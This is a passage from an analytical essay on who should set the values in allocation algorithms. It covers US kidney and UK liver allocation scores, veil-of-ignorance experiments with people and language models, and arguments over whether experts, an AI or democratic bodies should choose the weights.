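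The score isn't very accurate either, at 0.69. Allegheny's housing score is about as accurate in predicting homelessness, while the score that ranks liver patients reaches 0.87. OPTN replied that even a model with every available factor reached only about 0.71, and that it used the score to form two broad groups, not to rank individuals. That is a fair answer for people at opposite ends of the scale, but it doesn't justify treating two similar people differently because they fall on either side of the 20 per cent line.

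### Who was in the room

Patients took part at several stages. Transplant recipients and living donors attended the Dallas meeting alongside surgeons, nurses, social workers and data scientists. In a talk published as Data & Society's *Databite No. 140*, Robinson says OPTN's bylaws give patients, donors and their families at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rule.

The committee that drafted it had a larger share of doctors. On the attendance list for January 2013, 20 of the 26 members have medical degrees. That month the committee reviewed 225 public comments, of which 121 supported the proposal and 96 opposed it. Among the opponents, 43 worried about older patients and 29 about people with polycystic kidney disease.

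The committee considered these comments but didn't change the survival score. Simulations had suggested that people with polycystic disease would receive 830 transplants a year, the same as in 2010, but that those aged 50 to 64 would receive 412 instead of 475. The disease's patient foundation pointed out that its members tend to have fewer other illnesses, such as diabetes, than most candidates. OPTN declined to add the diagnosis to the formula, noting that diabetes was already in it. So the people Grawe had spoken for avoided the large losses LYFT would have brought, though many still lost something.

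Comments did change other details. For example, the committee dropped a plan to make every candidate state the lowest kidney quality she would accept, and kept the consent requirement only for the worst 15 per cent of kidneys.

Robinson doesn't think publishing data alone would have achieved even this much. People could argue about LYFT because someone had drawn the graphs and written plain summaries. He had also expected participation to collect opinions that people already held, but found that in the kidney debate people changed one another's views of what was fair.

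In thousands of pages of documents from the debate, Robinson found almost nothing about the map of local zones, which made a greater difference to a patient's chances than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. OPTN replaced the zones with circles around donor hospitals only after a New York lung patient sued in 2017. The committee also had no say over who got onto the list, which depends on access to doctors and on whether a hospital expects the patient to manage the aftercare.

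People with good healthcare used to join the transplant waiting list early and so build up more waiting time. Counting waiting time from the start of dialysis reduced that advantage, and Robinson reports that the gap in transplant rates between racial groups narrowed after 2014.

### How comparisons in pairs become weights

When candidates are ranked by category, one just inside the best 20 per cent for expected survival comes ahead of one just outside it, however long the second has waited. OPTN therefore began to plan "continuous distribution", which replaces these hard boundaries with one composite score (OPTN 2020). Software converts each characteristic of a candidate to a number from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results.

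Somebody then has to choose the weights openly. The older rules implied weights too, though sometimes nobody had noticed. Analysts who worked backwards from past lung allocation policy found that distance between donor and recipient had accounted for 81 per cent of the score, according to Optum Health Education (2022).

To gather views on the new weights, OPTN used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method associated with Thomas Saaty. Participants compare two considerations at a time and say which matters more, and by how much. For example, a participant might say that survival after a transplant matters twice as much as waiting time and four times as much as being close to the donor, and that waiting time matters three times as much as closeness. Each row below compares one consideration with all three, including itself. The row's average is the cube root of the product of its numbers, and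 the consideration's weight is that average divided by the sum of the three averages.

| | Survival | Waiting time | Closeness | Row average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Waiting time | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Closeness | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If survival counts twice as much as waiting time, and waiting time three times as much as closeness, then survival should count six times as much as closeness, but she said four. The averaging evens out this inconsistency.

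Two patients might be equally close to the donor, each scoring 0.5 for proximity. If the first scores 0.9 for survival and 0.2 for waiting time, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.9, the first wins by 0.63 to 0.52 with these weights. If the participant had swapped her weights for survival and waiting time, the second would win by 0.66 to 0.46.

The result also depends on who takes part. If 80 clinicians say survival matters twice as much as waiting time and 20 patients say the opposite, an average that weights all 100 answers equally makes survival count about one and a half times as much as waiting time. Giving the two groups an equal voice makes survival and waiting time count equally, a view that nobody in either group holds.

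The economist Alvin Roth, in *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), worried about using this method to derive priorities from interested parties, and doubted that it could integrate the different aspects they judged. His doubt is reasonable, because "survival matters twice as much as waiting" has no definite meaning until someone decides how many years of survival, and how many years of waiting, raise a candidate's score from 0 to 1. The people in Dallas had argued over something more concrete, a graph of who would lose transplants.

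### What happened to the answers

OPTN ran its kidney and pancreas exercises online from January to 23 March 2022. Anyone could take part, including patients and clinicians, so the participants were volunteers and not a sample of the population. In a summary of a conference talk on the method, Alcorn reports that hundreds of people took part in an earlier exercise.

On 30 March, OPTN's Patient Affairs Committee met to give a patient's view of particular results, and the kidney committee received the report two days later (OPTN, 2022). OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022) describes the answers as insight into trends across demographic groups. They didn't set the weights automatically. The working group that used them drew on other transplant experts and six committees, which included those for ethics and minority affairs but not the Patient Affairs Committee.

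Committee members later had a much more powerful tool. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* reports a way to simulate a year of allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. The researchers simulated 50,000 possible kidney policies and built a website where members could search for the best balance between several objectives. Members can see what each set of weights would do, which avoids the vagueness of pairwise questions. But they still have to tell the optimiser which balance they want, and they are a much smaller group than the people who filled in the online exercise.

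Lungs are already allocated by a composite score, and early studies show higher transplant rates under it, according to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026). The kidney reform appears to be unfinished in 2026. Kidney work reported to the board this year has included criteria for placing some kidneys faster, while the federal government reorganises the whole network. The United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that had run the network alone for more than 35 years, was still operating the allocation system in January. According to HRSA, the federal agency in charge, board members have said that contractor changes and funding interruptions are delaying their work.

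In March the board couldn't vote because it no longer had the patient and donor representation that the law requires (OPTN, 2026). It scheduled a special meeting for April to restore its authority. The requirement gives patients more than an advisory role, since the board can't act without enough of them, but it doesn't give them control over any weight.

### The British liver score

LYFT would have moved kidneys from older people to younger ones, but a score in the United Kingdom that also aims to maximise life years gained has moved livers from younger people to older ones.

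NHS Blood and Transplant, the UK's transplant authority, introduced its National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. For most livers from brain-dead donors, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient on the non-emergency list. The score is the time the patient is expected to live over the next five years with this liver, minus the time expected without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the offer.

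The five-year limit does a great deal of work. Here are two hypothetical patients:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years survived of the next five, without a transplant | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Years survived of the next five, with one | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| **Gain within five years** | **0.7** | **1.7** |
| **Gain over a whole life** | **27** | **12** |

The British limit puts the older patient ahead of the younger one, who would otherwise win easily. A young patient who is likely to survive for several years on the waiting list has little to gain within the window, and the decades after it aren't counted.

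*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the score was introduced, livers shifted from younger to older patients, death rates became equal across the age range, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. Someone who thinks a liver should go to the person in most immediate danger could call that a success, but it looks much worse to someone who wants to save the most years of life, which is the score's stated aim.

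*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), written with the authority's liver advisory group, defends the scheme by its results. The paper concludes that the scheme met its objectives because, in its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants didn't worsen. It adds that the authority investigates signs that the scheme may disadvantage some patients. These results are good evidence that the score does what its designers intended, but they don't show whether five years was the right limit. Two years of data also can't measure what a 30-year-old patient stands to lose over decades.

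The authority has changed the score since then. An earlier attempt to update the statistical estimates produced unexpected results, so the advisory group chose a more recent set of patients as the baseline, and the authority updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee and the advisory group, it set the factor for whether a patient was already in hospital to zero. That factor was statistically significant in the models for patients without cancer, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. The people in charge therefore overrode a pattern in the data. A separate change gives priority to some patients with sudden, severe liver failure on top of chronic disease. Many of them are in their thirties or forties, and 70 per cent used to die within 28 days, according to Royal Free Hospital's *Survival against odds*.

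In 2025 the scheme went through a public review. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for independent peer review of the algorithm, a monitoring committee that includes patients, and publication of the consultation's findings. The groups said that, seven years after the score took effect, the weight given to each variable was still unclear.

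## Would choosing behind a veil of ignorance settle which values to use?

The disputes over kidneys and livers were hard to settle partly because people knew where each rule would leave them. Clive Grawe may well have been right about LYFT, but a committee could always discount his argument as special pleading, since people with his disease stood to lose from it. The veil of ignorance seems to offer a way round this problem. The argument for using it to program an allocation algorithm goes like this:

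1. Fair terms are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.
2. People who didn't know their place would all choose the same terms.
3. An algorithm that allocates social goods should therefore apply those terms.

It is easy to accept that ignorance makes a choice fair when nobody has a special claim to what is being divided. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) gives the example of a friend who cuts a birthday cake without knowing which slice she will get. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) recounts the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to theories that look only at the pattern of shares and ignore how people came by what they have. Living donors' claim to priority under the kidney rule depends on this kind of history. People behind a veil could still vote for that priority, since any of them might turn out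 to be a donor, but on a view like Nozick's the donor has earned it whether or not anyone would vote for it.

### Rawls against Harsanyi

It's harder to believe that everyone behind the veil would choose the same terms, because the two theorists best known for the idea disagreed about what those terms would be. Suppose a society has five positions, with a fifth of the population in each, and can adopt one of three rules. The figures are invented incomes in thousands of dollars:

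| Rule | Worst-off | Second | Third | Fourth | Best-off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 66 | 32 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 26 | 34 | 50 | 28 |
| C | 15 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 20 |

John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a rational person behind the veil would assume she is equally likely to land in each position and choose the rule with the highest expected utility. If each extra unit of income adds the same amount to her utility, she chooses A, which gives her 32 on average. Under Rawls's maximin rule, she chooses C, because its poorest people have 15.

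Harsanyi's chooser doesn't have to choose A, because an extra thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If every doubling of income added the same amount to her utility, she would rank B first, A second and C last. She would prefer C only if she were much more averse to risk. *Biases in choices about fairness* traces the general result to the economist William Vickrey, who showed in 1945 that more aversion to risk means more aversion to inequality in the mathematics of utility.

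Rawls blocked this reasoning by denying the parties any probabilities. In *A Theory of Justice* they don't know what kind of society they belong to or how many people hold each position, so they have no evidence for the figure of one-fifth. Harsanyi's chooser assumes that all positions are equally likely because she has no reason to expect one over another. Rawls thought this was too weak a basis for a choice that people make once, that binds them for life, and that they must be able to justify to their descendants. He argued that without odds it makes sense to protect oneself against the worst position, at least when some positions would be intolerable and anything above a secure minimum matters much less. The parties can't rely on their own attitude to risk either, because the veil also hides their psychological dispositions, as *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* points out.

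The philosopher Richard Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, replied that these arguments support insurance rather than maximin. People insure their houses because a fire would ruin them, but they don't spend everything they have to make the worst case slightly better. If 12 is enough to live on, rule B already provides the insurance. Moving from B to C would raise the lowest income by 3 and lower the average by 8.

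Rawls's reason for withholding the odds is also weaker for a single algorithm than for a whole society. The committee that rewrote the US kidney rule knew how many people over 50 were on the waiting list and had simulated how many would get a kidney under each proposal. Its members would have had to ignore those figures to choose behind Rawls's veil. They could have used them behind Harsanyi's, but they would have had to favour the largest total benefit, which is roughly what LYFT offered.

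### What groups of students chose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought the dispute had lasted because each man was reasoning alone from his own point of view. So they and their colleagues put the question to groups of students, usually five at a time, in 98 experiments at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

The students learned about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. In the basic version, each student first practised alone. She chose a principle, then drew a slip from a bag that showed her income class and what she would have earned under each of the other principles. The group then talked for at least five minutes and voted by secret ballot, trying to agree unanimously on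 one principle that would determine everyone's pay. If they failed, the experimenters picked an income distribution at random.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78 per cent chose a high average with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose the highest average without a floor, and one chose the highest floor. Where the rules required unanimity, all but seven of 83 groups reached it. Those seven were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters stopped the discussion at the first impasse.

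In the discussions, students said they didn't want anyone to starve but worried that a high income floor would weaken the incentive to work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that the results support neither Rawls nor Harsanyi. That is a fair judgment of Rawls's prediction about what people would choose, but the experiment differs from his setup. A student who draws from a bag knows there are odds, even if she can't state them, while Rawls's parties have nothing to draw from.

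The verdict on Harsanyi is less certain, because a moderately risk-averse chooser might want something like rule B without caring about fairness. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) provides some evidence against this explanation. It measured students' attitudes to risk and found only one weak correlation with support for any principle. Students who were more willing to take risks liked Rawls's principle slightly better, which is the opposite of what risk aversion would predict.

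The students may not have set aside their own circumstances when choosing. One of them told his group, "I'm planning to be making a hell of a lot of money" later in life, and argued accordingly. Frohlich and Oppenheimer checked for this by comparing the Polish and North American students, who differed in age, finances, ambitions and attitudes to risk. None of these differences predicted which principle a group chose. The 1987 article did find that individual students tended to support the floor less if their parents paid more of their college costs, but the correlation was weak. University students are still a narrow sample, and none of them was choosing a rule to live under for decades.

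The groups agreed on a type of rule but chose different numbers, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone who wants to program the result. The floor averaged about $10,300 in Manitoba, $11,000 in Maryland and $11,300 in Florida, but $19,700 in Poland. Software can't apply a floor without a figure, and the figure can determine which rule is selected. With the three rules in the table, a floor of 4 or less selects A, a floor above 4 and up to 12 selects B, and a floor above 12 and up to 15 selects C. Rawls and Harsanyi could both accept the students' principle and then repeat their argument over where to set the floor. One student remarked that setting the floor too high is much like maximising it.

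### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues applied the method to software. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting game with three other players, who were really bots, and an "AI assistant". The four fields had different numbers of trees, so some players had a large advantage over others.

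The participant chose the principle the assistant would follow for the whole group. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had rich fields, or help the players who were worst placed. People in the control condition knew which field was theirs when they chose, while people behind the veil found out only afterwards.

The results below are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a choice behind the veil with the odds in the control condition. For example, if half the people in the control condition chose to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent did so behind the veil.

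| Study | Participants | What was different | Choosing to help the worst-off | Keeping a choice that no longer paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written version of the game | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with more people | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Game played in real time | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

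In their summary for DeepMind, where the team worked, Gabriel and McKee claim that the preference for helping the worst-off appeared in all five versions. The paper doesn't support this. When participants in study 5 saw only bar charts and neutral labels, without a phrase such as "the players who are most disadvantaged", the veil had no statistically clear effect. Weidinger and colleagues infer that people need a verbal description before they reason about the principles in moral terms. If they are right, whoever writes the description can affect the choice.

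The last column of the table comes from a follow-up question. After the game, the researchers put each participant in a random field and asked which principle she would choose for another round. The important cases were people whose first choice had helped them but would now help somebody else. In study 2, among such people who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the control group did.

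Part of that contrast was probably there from the start. A control participant in a poor field who chose to help the worst-off may have been helping herself, so it isn't surprising that she changed her mind in a rich one. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by standing by a principle. Even so, about a third of the people who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off abandoned the principle once it no longer benefited them.

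Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness drove the choices more than fear of getting a bad field. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in what they chose, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their explanations after seeing how the harvest had turned out, and people often find respectable reasons for what they have already done. Study 4 makes the fairness explanation harder to accept, because participants behind the veil still favoured the worst-off when they knew there were no other humans to treat fairly.

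These results favor Rawls's principle, but only over the one alternative that Weidinger and colleagues offered. Participants could not choose a high total with a guaranteed floor, the compromise that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups preferred, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing it. Their participants also chose alone and anonymously, with no discussion.

### Putting language models behind the veil

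In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents. They gave language models the roles of university students, had them speak in turn and asked each group to agree on one of the same four principles. In the main run, 29 of 33 AI groups chose a high average with a floor, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups used as a baseline.

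They conclude that AI groups are more uniform than human ones, partly because only 9 per cent of the AI groups failed to agree, against 21 per cent of the human groups. The human figure is misleading because its seven failures appear to be the Warsaw groups whose discussions the experimenters cut short. Across all of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments that required unanimity, the failure rate was 8 per cent, about the same as for the AI groups. Among groups that reached agreement, the AI groups were still more uniform, with 29 of 30 choosing the floor, compared with 23 of 27 human groups.

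That uniformity disappeared when Deck and colleagues changed the models. Of the 33 groups running on Chinese models, 14 chose the highest possible floor, which only one of 81 human groups had chosen, compared with four of the 33 groups on American models. Language mattered too. When the researchers described the agents' roles in English, 30 of 34 groups chose the average with a floor, but when they used Spanish, only 17 of 34 did and 15 failed to agree. If a ministry used such agents to find out what people would choose behind a veil, its choice of model might determine the answer.

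In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) sees more promise in language models, because a model has no class, race or childhood to forget. He proposes asking the same model to choose under several conditions: with an assigned identity, without knowing its position, with an equal chance of being each person, and with a chance of belonging to each group that matches the group's size. This would show whether the model responds to the odds, as Harsanyi's chooser would, or only to the word "fairness". Neuman also warns that training may simply have rewarded a model for sounding inclusive, and that a model's recommendation can't make a distribution legitimate.

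Choosing a principle does not settle how to program it. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) reports simulations in which software agents followed a Rawlsian rule while harvesting food. Their societies were more equal than those of ordinary agents, and the worst-off agent had greater well-being, but the smallest amount of resources held by any agent was not significantly larger. A programmer told to help the worst-off must therefore still decide whether to increase their well-being, their resources or something else. Measuring lives in DALYs raised the same problem.

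Rawls's principles may not apply to every allocation algorithm. He meant them for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute about whether that includes private companies or only institutions with legal force. There is a good case for including a county's housing score, but it is harder to say whether a company that sells scoring software to the county should be included.

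### Who decides what the veil hides?

Iason Gabriel, one of the DeepMind researchers, made the philosophical case for the method three years before the experiments, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about morality and can't always persuade one another, even when one of them is right. Building one moral theory into powerful software would therefore impose it on people who reject it. He suggests asking instead what people would agree to if they didn't know their social position or their own moral beliefs.

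Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they might also want to preserve opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off people in the world. He also expects people to choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a system that helps run healthcare, so he doesn't claim that one exercise behind the veil could supply values for every algorithm.

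Gabriel's veil hides much more than the one in the experiments. Weidinger and colleagues hid which field participants would get, but they let participants keep their politics, religion and memories. Rawls's text doesn't settle how much the veil should hide. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey couldn't tell whether he meant it to hide a person's income ambitions or ideology, and noted that a chooser with no values would have no basis for choosing.

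Whoever designs the veil therefore has a good deal of power over the result, even if the panel behind it is perfectly impartial. A panel's verdict on the British liver score might depend on whether its briefing covers the next five years of patients' lives or their whole lives. A panel judging LYFT would not think of Grawe's objection if its members knew that kidneys can fail at any age, but not the age at which polycystic disease usually makes them fail.

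Neuman reviews critics who think that hiding identity routinely does this kind of damage. Iris Marion Young argued that ideals of impartiality let a dominant group present its own standpoint as universal. Charles Mills argued that people who use a theory about idealised free and equal citizens may fail to recognise injustice in societies built on conquest and slavery. As Neuman puts the worry, a person who has to forget her race may also have to forget what racism does to people. Rawls can reply that his parties still know all general facts about society, including those about discrimination. But a general fact enters the discussion only if someone has recorded it and thought it relevant. In the kidney debate, for example, almost nobody raised the map of local zones.

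A defender of the veil can accept all this and still think the veil is useful. Neuman describes the original position as a way to test whether a principle depends on morally arbitrary advantages, and a test can help even if it doesn't produce the answer by itself. Grawe's argument passes this test because someone who didn't know whether her kidneys would fail at 25 or at 55 would have good reason to worry about a rule that strongly favoured 25-year-olds. The committee therefore could not dismiss the argument as self-interested. A hospital that defended the old zones only because it received more organs under them would fail, since that is no reason for someone who doesn't know where she lives to support them. People can test the designer's choices in the same way. If an agency publishes what its veil hides, anyone can argue that a missing fact belongs in the briefing, but they have to give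 a reason that other people could accept.

The veil can also help a decision-maker explain a painful trade-off. *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, which discusses the allocation of scarce medical resources, cites studies in which observers distrusted people who justified such choices on utilitarian grounds, but were more willing to accept the choices when they were justified from a perspective such as the veil. This is an advantage if the veil is well designed, but a badly designed one could win acceptance for a rule that doesn't deserve it.

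### Hypothetical and actual consent

Even a well-designed veil shows only what people *would* agree to. If the kidney committee had adopted LYFT and told Grawe, perhaps correctly, that he would have accepted it before he knew his diagnosis, he would have had a reason to think the rule wasn't rigged against him. But he would not actually have agreed to anything, and he could not have bargained over the terms or withdrawn his consent when the results came in.

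Actual consent has a weakness too, since people know their own position when they give it and sometimes have no alternative. A homeless applicant who signs a form accepting her score has consented, but she might have signed almost anything to get a place on the list, so her signature is little evidence that the score is fair. With hypothetical consent, we imagine people who are free from that pressure.

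According to Gabriel, a veil can help show that a principle is justified, while voting and public discussion can show that people have actively endorsed it, which he thinks makes it binding in a way that justification alone doesn't. He considers this endorsement especially important for systems that make decisions on a national or international scale. Weidinger and Gabriel took the same view of their own experiments in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023). They called the work a proof of concept with a fairly small online sample in the United Kingdom, and said that choosing principles for AI would also require "democratically legitimate avenues". A health agency that chose rule B after an honest exercise behind the veil could explain to a patient why the rule was fair to her, but it would need another answer if she asked who gave it the right to choose.

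## Should experts, an AI or a representative body set the values?

The agency could tell her that the right to choose belongs to whoever chooses best. Ashrafian makes this kind of case for an AI. He thinks irrationality and bias have marred the social contracts people wrote for themselves, and that a few elected representatives can't analyse all the data a good contract needs. He compares the AI with software that reads breast scans, which can be more accurate than an individual doctor, works 24 hours a day and can save money for a stretched health service.

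Human negotiators have a mixed record. They took ten years to rewrite the US kidney rule and still largely overlooked the local zones. Fast simulations might have shown the effect of the zones if someone had thought to run them.

But the comparison with breast scans is limited, because a biopsy can show whether the software was right about a tumour, while no later test can show whether homelessness should have counted for half of Allegheny's housing score.

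### Bay's reply to Ashrafian

In *Participation, prediction, and publicity*, Bay (2023) uses Rawls's theory to answer Ashrafian. He agrees that Ashrafian applies it at the right scale, to the basic institutions of a whole society, but has three objections to letting an AI write the contract.

Ashrafian wants an AI to write the contract. One objection draws on Rawls, who thought that people must agree on the terms of cooperation they live under. He credited people with the ability to form their own idea of a good life, and with a sense of justice that lets them act *from* fair principles and not merely in line with them. People who obey a contract that somebody else wrote may act in line with it, but they have used neither ability to make it. Bay concludes that no third party can dictate the terms, even one that the people built themselves. He has no such objection to software that helps human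 negotiators.

A defender of Ashrafian could fairly reply that software simulating Rawls's original position would be doing what Rawls himself did. The position is imaginary, and Rawls thought that one person could reason through it alone at any time. But Rawls published an argument that his readers could reject, while the President of Aipotue turns the software's output into law. Bay's objection is therefore much stronger against the President than against the simulation.

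Bay also argues that an AI can't be one of the free and equal parties Rawls had in mind. He says current AI agents aren't free because they carry out functions without intentions of their own. He also says differences in body, history and type of intelligence will always make them unequal to people, so he rules out mixed panels of humans and AI agents too. This objection is weaker, because people also differ in body and history, and Rawls based their equality on the two abilities above. Bay would need to show that no AI could ever have those abilities. An AI could also serve as an arbitrator instead of a party, just as two companies can let an outsider settle their terms. But an arbitrator's power depends on the parties agreeing to use her, which leads back to the objection about authorship.

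For the last objection, Bay borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between scientific prediction and prophecy. Astronomers can predict the sunrise because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Societies aren't, partly because nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Popper did allow some conditional predictions about people, for example that shortages and price controls will create a black market if nobody enforces the rules. Bay therefore accepts short-term forecasts but thinks that long-range, large-scale predictions of human behaviour can't ground decisions about basic institutions. He notes that few economists foresaw how widely people would work from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, or the inflation that followed.

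Bay supports this with Rawls's refusal to give the parties any probabilities. But that refusal applied only to people choosing principles, and Rawls allowed legislators, who come later, to use general facts about their society. A ban on long-range forecasts would also rule out state pensions, which depend on guesses about births, wages and deaths decades ahead. A government that refused to make those guesses would still have to set a contribution rate. Bay's objection is stronger against Ashrafian's proposal in particular, because that proposal would need forecasts of whole lives under institutions that have never existed.

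Some of these points matter even to people who aren't Rawlsians. Utilitarians such as Harsanyi want the arrangement with the best results, so they have no reason to mind who wrote the contract unless people live worse under terms they had no part in making. They can also ignore the point about equality, but not the one about prediction, because they need forecasts more than Rawls did. Someone who thinks it is wrong for people to be subject to a power they can't control, even a benevolent one, will still accept the objection about authorship without needing anything else from Rawls.

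In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take over*, Innerarity (2023) opposes delegation on different grounds. He accepts that a society could hand political decisions to an AI, but he doubts that AI will ever surpass people in political intelligence and expects regrettable losses if a society tries. His argument rests partly on a prediction about what software will be able to do, and such predictions get riskier as AI improves. The objection about authorship doesn't rely on that prediction, because it would apply equally to a flawless machine.

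An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) argues that treating people as free means treating them as "self-authenticating sources of claims", people whose demands count because they are the ones making them. An agency that governs by prediction may fail to do this even if its predictions are accurate and unbiased. The essay leaves room for an official who can give her own reasons beyond the output. In Allegheny, an applicant has nothing to argue with if a worker tells her only that she scored 6, but if the worker explains that the county prioritizes people who are likely to stay homeless, and why, she can at least reply that this is the wrong priority.

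### Questions of fact and questions of weight

Human experts could write the terms instead of an AI. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare this "epistocratic" approach, in which experts on values decide, with democratic ones, in which the people affected decide. They divide decision-making into three steps: identifying the reasons that bear on a decision, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict.

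Experts have the clearest advantage where a step depends on facts. A statistician can estimate how long a 50-year-old will live with a particular kidney, and a surgeon knows whether hospitals can keep everyone's test results up to date. But neither has special knowledge of how many life years the country should give up to raise older patients' share of transplants by one percentage point. The kidney committee's compromise implied a figure of about 760 a year.

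Technical choices aren't always easy to tell from value choices. The five-year window in the British liver score decides whether a 30-year-old or a 60-year-old gets the liver, even though it looks like a technical setting. Affected people also know facts that experts miss. Clive Grawe came from a family in which kidneys fail at about 55, so he understood what LYFT would do to such a family.

Moral philosophers might claim expertise in the weights themselves. They are good at finding contradictions, but they disagree about which theory is right and whether there is a single right answer. Steingrüber and Baum argue that this uncertainty leaves a "justificatory gap". If somebody could prove that a set of weights was correct, the proof would justify imposing it. Since nobody can, democrats want to justify the weights by how people chose them.

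Experts could try to fill the gap with a decision rule for moral uncertainty. The rule that Steingrüber and Baum discuss, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", multiplies each theory's score for an option by one's confidence in the theory and adds up the results. Suppose a panel is 60 per cent confident that organs should go to the neediest and 40 per cent confident that they should go to those who gain most:

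| | Score if need is what matters | Score if gain is what matters | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for the neediest | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| A compromise rule | 7 | 8 | 7.4 |

The panel should pick the compromise, even though it thinks the theory behind strict priority is more likely to be true. This is a sensible way for a panel to handle its own doubts. But the panel supplied the 60 and the 40, and it assumed that a 10 under one theory means the same as a 10 under the other. Patients who started with 90 and 10 instead would pick strict priority, by 9 to 7.1.

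Democrats also have a mathematical argument, Condorcet's jury theorem. It shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time in a group of 101 and about 99.9 per cent in a group of 1,001. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the figures fall to 16 and 0.1 per cent. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters influence one another, that the theorem could also support a large panel of experts, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which is what the democrats were unsure about. The theorem therefore does more to support juries on questions of fact than on how much weight each consideration should get.

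Steingrüber and Baum find a different argument more promising, that imposing values on people can amount to coercion. Whether it does depends on the alternatives. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce someone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. They therefore suggest that experts could avoid coercing anyone by keeping several AI systems with different values available. That might work for assistants but not for kidney allocation, because a second algorithm would have to draw on the same supply of organs. An applicant in a county with a single housing queue has no alternative either. The demand for democratic justification is therefore stronger for public allocation than for most of the products discussed in the literature on AI values.

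### Danaher's worry about rule by algorithm

Experts can at least explain their reasons, but software may not be able to. Danaher (2016) bases an argument about political legitimacy on this difference in *The threat of algocracy*. He models it on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Rule by experts and rule by software are both tempting because, if some decisions are better than others and one group or machine finds the better ones more often, it seems perverse not to put it in charge.

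Danaher worries mainly about opacity, meaning that people might read everything about a system and still not understand why it decides as it does. He is less concerned about secrecy, which an agency could cure by publishing its code. Opaque algorithms would limit people's chances to take part in public decisions, and even to follow them. For example, an optimiser might find weights for allocating kidneys that beat the current ones on every objective the committee cares about, through interactions that no member can explain. The committee would then have to choose between using weights it can't explain to patients and rejecting them, in which case some patients would die who would have lived.

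He considers two responses, resisting such systems or accommodating them in some way that keeps people involved. He expects neither to work without sacrificing other things we value in public decision-making.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or the duties they owe the public. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so he doubts that the usual tests of legitimacy fit it. That may be correct for a society governed by software alone, but in Allegheny the county's officials still have duties to applicants when they use a score.

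Danaher's problem is also less urgent for the systems that exist today. Allegheny combines its four predictions by simple addition, up to a total of 30 points, so most people can understand that step even if the models behind the predictions are harder to follow. Homeless clients could have argued about whether homelessness should supply 15 of those points, and the lack of an invitation kept them out more than the lack of a better explanation did.

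### Himmelreich's case against more participation

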